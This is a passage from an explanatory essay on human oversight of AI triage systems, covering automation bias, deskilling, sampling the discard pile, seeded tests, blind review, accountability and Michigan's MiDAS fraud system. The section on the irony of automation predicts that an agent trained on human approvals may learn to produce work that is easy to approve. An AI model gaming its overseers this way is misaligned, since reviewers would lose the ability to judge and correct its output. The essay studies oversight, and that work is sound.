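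The two results also differ less than they appear to. The Norwegian data are still consistent with a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss in this group. Learning could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

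### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is going on. But the operator has to take over when the system fails, usually in the rare and difficult cases that require the most practice.

Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning runs as follows:

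1. An agent produces plans, searches and actions faster than a person can review them, and keeps asking for approval. The person starts approving without paying much attention.
2. The person does less of the underlying work, so they lose practice and no longer know the details of the case.
3. They fall back on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.
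4. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. This weakens scrutiny further.

The first three steps have some support, but much of it comes from people using AI for tasks such as writing essays rather than overseeing agents. The programmers' shortcuts are more relevant to oversight. The fourth step is a prediction. It follows if approval is an unreliable measure of quality, as it is with flattering answers, but Mitchell and colleagues present no system in which the whole cycle has occurred.

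The best reply is that this decline depends on how people organise the work. A person who gets checkable evidence, practises regularly and reviews only the cases that need judgment does more than approve the machine's output. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this and recommend many such changes, but they doubt that better displays would be enough without changes to workloads and incentives.

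Some skills may also stop mattering. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, which people could safely lose because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that language models threaten broader abilities, such as critical reasoning, without being reliable enough to replace them. The point about reliability weakens as models improve. It probably matters little if an analyst forgets how to write a log query by hand, but forgetting what normal traffic looks like is more serious, because they need that knowledge to notice that the query left something out.

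### How it looks from inside a SOC

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. In almost all the interviews, practitioners rated over-reliance highest among five risks of using language models, above fabricated answers and data leaks. One security chief said "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks" to describe how practitioners' fears had changed.

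A SOC manager said that over-reliance develops gradually. People find that a model works in daily life, so they begin to trust it at work. They skip one review because that is easier, then another, until the model is making more of the decisions and nobody has noticed. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check the model's output.

They attributed over-reliance to inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, and machine explanations that sound right but are wrong. Some also said people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine, even though the organisation may still hold them to account.

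Some of them thought that models help junior staff most, while others said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. These views are hard to reconcile. Most wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, which is hard to square with the evidence on fatigue. That approach would reduce missed attacks at first, but it would also add to the false alerts that lead analysts to stop looking.

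The interviews show what practitioners worry about, but they don't measure how often those problems occur. The researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks, and people interested in language models were more likely to volunteer. It may be more telling that nearly all the interviewees recommended grounding a model's answers in the SOC's own documents, but only one reported doing it.

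### Signs of over-reliance

Managers would like to detect over-reliance before an attack gets through. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a version of GPT-4 instructed to give plausible false information. The tasks were ranking survival equipment, summarising an article and planning a trip.

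On the trip task, people who accepted more of the false information typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who accepted less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the text. On the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the model went back to its answer for each item, while others read it once and then worked alone. None of the groups with high over-reliance showed careful reading at the start. Some people paused and questioned the model but still accepted its answer, so hesitation was not a reliable sign of independence.

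These patterns may not carry over to a SOC. The model was designed to be wrong, so copying from it was usually a mistake. The university SOC's analysts reused most of their companion's drafts, but they may often have been right to.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, for fewer disagreements as work gets harder, and for analysts who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, an analyst may be faster because of practice, or disagree less because the agent has improved. Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and analysts who know their review times are tracked can leave a ticket open without working on it.

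### What the remedies achieve and cost

**Judging before seeing the machine's answer** is the most direct remedy for anchoring, and it leaves a record of what the analyst thought alone. But it gives up most of the time the machine would save, because the analyst has to work through the whole case. Analysts can also still defer once they see the answer, as the radiology residents did. An organisation could limit this step to serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

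**Showing evidence before the verdict** takes less work from the analyst, since the machine still gathers the material. When the university SOC's companion began to include screenshots, analysts used it far more, but nobody measured whether they caught more of its errors. The analyst still depends on the machine to choose the evidence, and even true evidence can mislead if it is selective.

**Forced pauses** are a type of cognitive forcing function, a technique that makes people think at the moment of decision. Later work most often cites Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) for these techniques. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance, and Liu and colleagues warn that forcing functions add mental effort and can push people into rejecting good advice. A pause also doesn't guarantee thought. *Individual differences predict low prevalence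 visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and that one of them, making people respond more slowly, didn't help. A 30-second pause on each of 500 daily alerts would take more than four hours, but limiting it to the 40 most serious would reduce that to 20 minutes.

**Explanations** are popular with practitioners, who want reasons and sources they can check. Sánchez cautions that an explanation written after a prediction may not reflect how the model reached it, and can raise trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the SOC interviewees shared this doubt. An explanation helps most when the analyst can verify it quickly, for example by opening the log entry it cites. If they can't, it adds to their reading and gives them another reason to agree with the machine.

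**Training** in the use of AI may reduce over-reliance, but the evidence so far is weak. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without the course.

**Bursts of frequent targets** were the only remedy of the seven that helped people find rare targets. Participants had short periods of common targets, with feedback on their answers, which made them more willing to report a target in the ordinary work that followed but also led to more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues report that falsely telling people they have missed something can have a similar effect, but an employer who did this would be deceiving staff and might lose their trust in honest feedback.

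**Rotation and regular unaided work** address both boredom and loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them, but the evidence is indirect and partly discouraging. The Polish doctors were already doing some colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether for a period and showed no clear loss. Longer stretches without the machine may therefore work better than switching back and forth, though no one has compared the two.

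Working unaided gives worse results when the machine is useful. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 7.6 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. If they did one examination in ten without it, they would miss polyps in about one more patient for every 130 they examined. Practising on old cases with known answers would avoid those extra misses, but it takes working time and the analyst knows that nothing is at stake.

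## How can the loop itself be checked?

An analyst's approval can't be the only safeguard, because analysts sometimes approve wrong verdicts, and their approvals contain no evidence about discarded items. To check the loop, somebody has to test the reasoner and the analyst together, using evidence that neither of them chose.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only under four conditions:

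- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work provides none.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

For items in the discard pile, an analyst lacks the first two. The other two depend on how managers design the job. If managers count closed tickets, analysts have a reason to agree quickly. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand because they fear they can't justify changing it. If managers also asked for written reasons on a random sample of approvals, the effort of agreeing would be closer to that of disagreeing.

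Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that anyone catches errors. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to test oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias. Only an empirical test measures performance, by giving overseers real errors to find and counting how many they catch, but it costs much more.

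### Oversight as a detection task

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer as a detector of the machine's errors. Catching an error is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and overriding a correct answer is a false alarm. As in the search for rare targets, the results depend on both the overseer's ability to tell errors from correct answers (sensitivity) and their threshold for reporting an error (response bias).

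Imagine three analysts who each review 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them wrong:

| Analyst | Errors caught | Right verdicts overridden | Share of all verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 9% |
| B | 30% | 8% | 9% |
| C | 56% | 1% | 4% |

The last column shows the override rate, which any system can record automatically. A and B have the same rate, although A catches nearly three times as many errors. A and C are equally sensitive, but C demands more evidence before objecting. Clearer instructions about the consequences of a miss may be enough for C, while B needs better evidence or more training.

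A sudden fall in how often analysts override the reasoner is worth investigating. It could mean that the reasoner has improved or that the analysts have stopped checking its work, and the organisation needs cases with known answers to tell which.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways detection can fail: the overseer doesn't have the relevant information, doesn't notice it, or misinterprets it. Training and better displays can help with the last two. With the discard pile, the overseer doesn't have the information, so someone has to look in the pile to get it.

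### Sampling the discard pile

The most direct check on the reasoner is to read a random sample of what it dismissed. In the earlier example, the filter receives a million items a day, 100 of which matter. It passes on 99 of those 100 and dismisses about 990,000 items, including the other one that matters.

Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 random discards and finds nothing important. If 0.1% of the discards mattered, a sample of this size would come up empty only about 5% of the time, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the discards matter. (Dividing three by the sample size gives the same limit.)

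But 0.1% of 990,000 is 990 items. If the queue held 99 important items and the pile held 990, recall would be 9%. A clean sample of 3,000 could therefore come from a filter that finds almost everything or from one that misses ten of every eleven important items.

If the filter misses one important item a day, a daily sample of 3,000 discards will include a missed item about once every 330 days. To show that recall on a given day was above 90%, the reviewer would have to read about 236,000 discards without finding anything important, which would take nearly 8,000 hours at two minutes each. Pooling samples across days helps if the filter and the stream stay the same. Thirty daily samples with no important items would show that the filter misses at most about 33 a day, so recall is at least 75%, but reading them would still take 100 hours a day.

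Reviewers can improve their chances of finding a missed item by sampling discards that scored just below the cut-off. If the missed item is among the 9,900 highest-scoring discards, a sample of 3,000 from that group has a 30% chance of including it. This sample leaves out important items with very low scores, so it can't replace a random sample of all discards.

Random sampling is good at revealing large failures, such as a software update that makes the reasoner dismiss every scanned document, but poor at revealing rare ones. It also depends on reviewers recognising an important item when they see one. The random slots that help a reasoner learn can be part of the sample if every discarded item has a known chance of selection.

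### How a court samples rejected documents

Discard sampling works better in legal review, where relevant documents are more common. The US District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), set out a procedure for companies that use software to choose which documents their lawyers read. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the comparisons of review methods described earlier, was the court's special master. The test has four steps:

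1. The company draws 500 random documents from those it marked as relevant, 500 from those that people read and rejected, and 2,000 from those that the software excluded without human review.
2. It mixes the 3,000 documents and hides which group each came from.
3. A lawyer who knows the case judges every document without seeing the earlier decision.
4. The company scales up each result to the size of its group and estimates recall.

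Suppose a company has marked 50,000 documents as relevant, people have rejected 100,000 and the software has excluded 850,000. The lawyer finds 450 relevant documents in the first sample, 25 in the second and 12 in the third. Scaled up, these counts give estimates of 45,000 relevant documents found, 5,000 that people wrongly rejected and 5,100 that the software excluded. Estimated recall is 45,000 out of 55,100, or about 82%. People wrongly rejected almost as many relevant documents as the software excluded, which a sample of only the software's discards would not have shown.

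The estimate is rough, since finding twelve relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 is consistent with anything from about 2,600 to 8,900 relevant documents among those the software excluded. Under the court's order, recall of around 70–80% is consistent with an adequate review, but recall alone doesn't decide whether the review is adequate. The two sides also look at what the missed documents contain. If the rejected groups still hold a substantial number of relevant documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the company repeats the test as needed.

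In this example, about 1 in 170 of the items the software discards is relevant. In the stream of a million items, only 1 in 990,000 is, so a sample of the same size would almost certainly contain no relevant items.

### Seeded test items

Because important items are rare, a checker can test the loop by seeding the data with extra ones whose answers are known. For example, a checker could slip 300 invented customs forms into the stream, each modelled on a real purchase for a missile programme. If the loop finds all 300, the checker can be 95% confident that the loop misses less than about 1% of items of that kind.

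Seeds, which are test items with known answers, should enter at the start of the stream. Placing them directly in the analyst's queue would test only the analyst. If the loop finds only 270 of 300 harmful seeds, the records might show that the reasoner dismissed 24 and the analyst rejected 6. The checker also needs harmless seeds, because otherwise an analyst who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

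The checker has to intercept seeds before anyone acts on them and keep the analyst's marks on them out of the training data. If the reasoner learns from the seeds, it may get better at finding seeds but not real threats.

Airports use seeded items on a large scale. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of them. When a screener reports a suspicious object, the system immediately shows whether it was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

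In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In the early years, each screener had to take about 100 tests before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people instead of chance. That may be enough to compare groups. Reaching 90%, which is better for decisions about individuals, took between 357 and 728 tests per screener, depending on the period.

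The scores also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a covert item. However, screeners found 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for TIP images. TIP scores can therefore show which screeners perform better, but they are probably higher than the share of real threats those screeners find.

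### When the seeds become too familiar

TIP scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had got better at finding threats or had memorized the images. The average screener took 345 tests every six months, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and each object appeared in four images. Even with a tenth of the images replaced every year, a screener who stayed for all four years would have seen each object about four times.

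Some images also look false. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners judged that 34% of 600 TIP images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In one, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. These flaws seem to make little difference to the scores. In a later paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 screeners spotted threats more easily when the threats lined up badly with the rest of the bag, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

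A more serious objection is that seeds resemble threats somebody already knows about. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that seeded targets helped students notice rare targets in a search for letters. With two kinds of target, however, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the seeds. Eye tracking suggested that the seeds drew students' attention to the features of the kind they saw most often. Seeding can therefore make analysts better at finding the kinds of threat that are seeded, while leaving them just as likely to miss other kinds.

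A checker can reduce this problem by holding back some types of seeds, so that each test includes a type that neither the reasoner nor the analyst has seen before. But even those seeds are limited to what the checker can imagine.

### Blind tests and blind second review

People may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, therefore disguises its tests as real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality division invents a suspect, obtains a police case number and delivers the evidence to the police property room in the usual packaging. Between 2015 and 2018, the division submitted 973 test cases. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 of those as tests.

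The laboratory's firearms section also uses blind verification, in which a second examiner judges the same evidence without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusion, so the first answer can't influence the second. In a triage loop, blind review can reveal items that the analyst saw and wrongly rejected. If an analyst rejects 10 of the 99 important items in a day's queue, they end up among roughly 10,000 rejected items. A second analyst who rereads 500 of the rejected items at random has about a 40% chance of coming across at least one of the 10. Blind review can't reveal a mistake that both analysts make, or an item that the reasoner never passed on.

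The checker also needs a rule for inconclusive answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 test cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. Examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer, or about 43%. (The paper gives 40.3%, apparently because its total includes 29 items unsuitable for comparison.) When the items came from different guns, 74% of the answers were inconclusive.

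The laboratory counted all of these as satisfactory, partly because it had deliberately included some poor evidence. That may be fair, but under the same rule an analyst who marked every alert "uncertain" would have no recorded errors. Checkers should decide before the test which items are clear enough to require a definite answer.

### Running a second filter

A second filter can search everything the first one discarded for missed items. The organisation runs both filters on the same stream, and people review the items that only one of them forwards.

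The overlap also gives an estimate of what both filters missed. Suppose one filter finds 90 important items, the other finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The second filter found 80% of the first one's items (72 out of 90). If it also found 80% of all important items, there must be 100 in total. Together the filters found 98, so they missed two. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

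The estimate assumes that the filters make independent mistakes. If they tend to miss the same items, the overlap might be 78 instead of 72. They would then have found 92 of the 100 items, but the formula would give a total of about 92, suggesting that they had missed almost nothing. Two filters trained on the same analyst's marks are especially likely to do this, so a slightly less accurate filter that works differently may be the better choice.

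### Watching for drift

Drift measures track changes in the incoming data, the scores, the size of the queue and the share of items that analysts confirm. They take little effort to run and can quickly reveal a broken data feed or a new kind of traffic. They are much worse at revealing a loss of recall.

If the filter's recall fell from 99% to 50%, the daily queue would shrink only from 10,098 items to 10,049. Nobody would notice, especially in a SOC where daily alert counts can vary fivefold. Confirmed finds would fall from 99 a day to about 50, which is easier to see, but managers might think this meant there were fewer threats. Seeded items can help distinguish a drop in threats from a failing filter. If the loop still finds as many seeds as before, there may really be fewer threats, but if it finds only half as many, the filter is probably failing.

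### Logs that connect conclusions to evidence

A log can show where a known mistake entered the loop. Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief propose that each item carry a record of its source, the system action that flagged it and every decision analysts made about it. If the log also kept scores and software versions, an investigator who found the mistaken mark on the dental firm's form could list the later forms that fell below the cut-off because of that mark.

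The practitioners would also keep each judgment as the analyst first made it, so that nobody can revise it in hindsight, and score it once the outcome is known. One measure they suggest is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. An analyst who gave an 80% chance that the dental firm was a front would score 0.04 if it was and 0.64 if it wasn't.

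A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a useful log must also include the searches it ran and the records they returned. Even a complete log won't contain evidence that nobody collected, and reviewers can't score a dismissed item until its outcome is known. The practitioners acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated their approach over a long period.

### Why samples, seeds and outcomes are needed together

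Suppose 80 of the day's 100 important items are of a familiar kind and 20 are of a new kind. If the loop catches 99% of the familiar items but only 5% of the new ones, its real recall is about 80%. Testing it with seeds modelled on the familiar kind would give an estimate of 99%.

The loop misses about 20 items a day, nearly all of them belonging to a new kind of threat. A daily random sample of 3,000 discards would include one of them about every 17 days. If one missed item in 50 later came to light, perhaps because an attack succeeded or a partner agency reported it, the organisation would learn of about 12 a month and so discover the new threat sooner than it would by sampling.

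The checker can't tell from outcomes alone how many items the loop misses, because nobody knows what share of missed items is later discovered. A year of daily samples would contain about 22 missed items, enough to estimate that the loop was missing between 12 and 30 a day. The checker could also turn the known cases into new seeds and use them to test whether a repair had worked. The checker can use random samples to estimate the total loss, seeds to test particular kinds of item with little effort, and later outcomes to find kinds that nobody thought to seed.

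### Proposals for intelligence work

In June 2026 a researcher at the US National Intelligence University proposed five changes to how intelligence agencies use generative AI. Analysts would mark what AI contributed to a report and describe the prompts they used. Agencies would reinforce methods that protect dissent, such as devil's advocacy. They would also use several models alongside human judgment, train analysts in the limits of AI, and create audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews to examine how AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

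Most of these can be tested, but some tests would measure only whether staff followed the procedure. An auditor could compare the AI label on a report with the log and find passages that the analyst failed to mark. Influence on an analyst's thinking is much harder to mark. The same proposals describe AI as a co-author that shapes how analysts frame a question, and an analyst may adopt a machine's framing without copying any of its text.

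Training is easier to evaluate. An agency could give analysts a mix of sound drafts and drafts with planted errors before and after a course, count the errors they catch and the false alarms they raise, and compare the results with those of colleagues who had not yet taken the course. It could test the use of several models as it would test a second filter, by measuring how often the models make the same mistake.

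After-action reviews that start only from known failures can't show whether a practice is linked to failure. Suppose a review finds that analysts accepted an AI draft without checking its sources in eight of ten failed reports. They may have done the same in eight of ten successful ones. Reviewing a random sample of successful reports as well would let reviewers compare the two rates. The proposals include no trials and no thresholds for action.

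### Who should run the checks, and when should they stop the system?

The people who check the loop should be independent of the analysts and the software's developers. Houston's quality division, for example, is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to executive management. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at results over time and can lead to retraining or redesign. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts. In a triage loop, the analyst provides real-time oversight, and a quality team with access to the discard pile should provide systemic oversight.

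The organisation should name one person who can suspend the reasoner. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk of diffuse responsibility, since each overseer might assume that the other was dealing with a problem.

Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to test, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test. In practice, the organisation can decide based on the size of the failure it needs to detect. Suppose the loop normally finds 95% of seeds and 85% would be unacceptable. The organisation could suspend the reasoner if the loop misses 11 or more of 100 seeds. A loop that still finds 95% would fail this test only about 1% of the time, while one that finds 85% would fail about 90% of the time.

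At ten seeds a day, each test would take ten days. That may be acceptable for detecting gradual decline, but it is too slow for a new version of the software, which could dismiss ten million items in that time. The team should therefore test a new version on all the seeds before release and continue the daily tests afterwards. One missed item can also justify action. If a serious attack turns out to have been discarded, the team should search for similar items immediately instead of waiting for the next batch of seeds.

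The organisation has to set these limits before it sees the results. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, people can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight. Under EU regulation, many airports already require screeners whose TIP scores fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The reasoner should have to meet a similar standard.

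Suspension can be partial. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. A SOC could stop automatic dismissal for one type of alert, lower the cut-off, or return to the previous version of the filter, which it needs to keep ready and test with the same seeds. If the only alternative is for analysts to read a million items a day, managers will be under great pressure to leave a failing reasoner running.

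## Who is answerable when the loop fails?

Suppose that the dental firm in the first example was a front after all. Because of the analyst's mistaken "irrelevant" mark, the reasoner scored a similar form at 0.55, below the cut-off of 0.7, and no analyst read it. A licensing official found no warning on file and approved the firm's next import. At least five people helped to bring this about:

| Person | What they did | What would have stopped the miss |
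|---|---|---|
| Developer | Let a single mark lower the score of every similar purchase | Waiting for a second analyst's mark |
| Whoever set the threshold | Chose 0.7 | Choosing 0.5 |
| Manager | Staffed the queue for two minutes a record | Allowing time to check who owns a firm |
| Analyst | Believed the firm's account of itself | Asking for the ownership records |
| Official | Treated the lack of a warning as clearance | Making a separate check |

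All five contributed causally, since a change in any row would have stopped the miss. Causation therefore can't single anyone out.

Blame depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on whether they had a fair chance to act differently. If an ownership check takes 20 minutes, checking all 500 records in the day's queue would take about 21 people a full day. An analyst with two minutes per record could check ownership for very few of them. Unless the analyst should have noticed something about this form, most of the blame belongs to the manager, or to whoever set the manager's budget.

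Legal liability can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. For instance, courts often make employers pay for their employees' negligence. The duty to explain is separate from both blame and liability, because the person who owes an explanation may be unable to give one. The official has to answer to the minister, but only the developer knows how the mark changed the score, and only the person who chose 0.7 knows the reason for that value.

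### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after release changes in ways its makers didn't program and its operators can't predict, so neither group has enough control to deserve blame. Yet society is unlikely to give up such machines. In the customs case, nobody instructed the reasoner to ignore lathes bought by small importers.

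The best reply is that people can foresee a rate of failure without foreseeing any particular failure. The filter in the first example misses two of the 20 important records that arrive each day, so whoever runs it at that cut-off accepts about 730 misses a year, even though nobody can name them in advance. An organisation that has never measured its misses has also made a choice. This reply closes much of the gap, but not all of it. If an organisation tested its filter properly and the filter still misses a kind of threat that nobody had reason to expect, there may be no one who deserves blame, though somebody can still owe compensation.

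Failures are also harder to trace when several agents share the work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a survey of how such partnerships go wrong, points out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so an error can grow along the way and be difficult to attribute. The problem is more about finding evidence than about deciding who is answerable, since the organisation chose whether to keep a log of each agent's work.

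### The moral crumple zone

When the loop fails, people may blame the wrong person more often than they find no one to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

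One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light appeared to show that a relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The valve was stuck open, and the operators who had relied on the light received much of the blame.

Triage loops can easily produce crumple zones because their logs record the analyst's decisions but may omit the manager's. In the customs case, the log shows the analyst's name, the date and the time beside the word "irrelevant". It probably has no entry for the meeting at which a manager decided that two minutes was enough. An investigator who starts from the log will reach the analyst first and may not look further.

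Elish's argument rests on case studies, so it can't show how often this happens. Some operators would still deserve blame, such as an analyst who had an hour to spare but marked the form without opening it. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "moral outsourcing" for the opposite failure, in which decision-makers under stress hand ethical and legal responsibility to a machine that seems objective. The same analyst could be a scapegoat in one case and hiding behind the software in another, so an investigator has to find out how much control the analyst had in each.

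### Can the organisation take all of it?

A third position is that an organisation remains fully responsible for the tools it uses. It chose the software, set the threshold, decided how many analysts to hire and gained from the savings. It can also test the whole loop, which a single analyst can't do.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) makes a version of this argument for the armed forces. When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer handles the launch more safely, but the pilot is still responsible. Militaries already have rules that assign responsibility when ships run aground or aircraft crash, and Kahn expects them to write similar rules for commanders and operators of autonomous systems. Militaries can also shape how their people use a machine through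 training, testing and doctrine.

The comparison with a carrier launch is only partly reassuring for triage. A failed launch is obvious within seconds, and investigators know which aircraft and pilot to look at, whereas a discarded customs form may never be discovered.

In practice, holding the organisation responsible may also mean that a public body pays from public funds while everyone who made the decisions carries on as before. Responsibility has to fall on particular people inside the organisation to change what they do.

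### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Governments often respond to this problem by requiring a person to review the machine's output. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that they fail in two ways:

1. People mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They often follow bad advice, and they override good advice in ways that don't make decisions better.
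2. The requirement then gives cover to systems that an agency should not be using. Officials can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it, and that person becomes the one to blame.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case.

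Kahn is far keener on adopting AI than Green is, but agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. Kahn adds that requiring one can increase the load on people already making decisions under stress.

A named human decision-maker is worth having even if that person doesn't catch most errors, because someone who has been wrongly accused needs a person who can hear new evidence and change the result. A power to stop the system is also likely to go unused if nobody in particular holds it. Green's argument is convincing against using a reviewer as proof that a system is safe, but much weaker against giving people somebody to appeal to. An agency can offer an appeal without claiming that the reviewer proves the system is safe.

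### MiDAS

Between 2013 and 2015, the US state of Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud with no human review. The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), handled unemployment benefits for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. The agency was under severe financial pressure. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), state unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state had cut $3 billion in spending over three years.

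MiDAS compared workers' benefit claims with what employers had reported paying them, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Accused workers said in lawsuits that the system then sent an online questionnaire, often to an account the person had stopped using, and found them guilty of fraud by default if they didn't answer in time. According to a document filed with the Maryland General Assembly, they then faced the highest fraud penalty in the nation, immediate seizure of wages and tax refunds, and possible referral for prosecution.

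Government Technology reported that the system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and went through cases dating back to 2007. Over roughly that period it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

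MiDAS had a precision of about 7%, almost twice the customs filter's 3.6%. That would be respectable for a queue of cases to investigate, since an investigator might think it worth checking 14 cases to find one real fraud. The harm came from treating each flag as proof of fraud and acting on it. Whoever decided that a flag was enough to take someone's wages made a bigger mistake than whoever wrote the matching rule.

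Staff had some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872 (47.5%), according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| Type of case | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement (interim) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

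Almost half of the accusations involving staff were wrong, so a person's involvement did not guarantee a sound accusation. The error rate in these cases was about half that of the others, but human involvement may not be the reason. Nobody assigned the cases at random, and staff may have handled those in which the worker had replied or the evidence was stronger. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single click. The figures also come from the agency's review of its own decisions.

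In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage figures. Suppose that someone earns $1,000 a week for seven weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining six weeks of the quarter. Averaging the $7,000 over 13 weeks gives $538 a week, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden earnings in every week of the claim. An employee who looked only at the average would have agreed with the software. To find the mistake, the employee would have needed weekly pay records and the time to request them.

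The 22,427 fully automated cases averaged about 230 a week while MiDAS ran alone. Six full-time staff could have reviewed them all, spending an hour on each.

The agency stopped automating fraud findings in August 2015 and had trained staff make them instead. A state audit the following spring found that the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A worker who isn't told the reasons can't point out that the wages in question were earned before the layoff.

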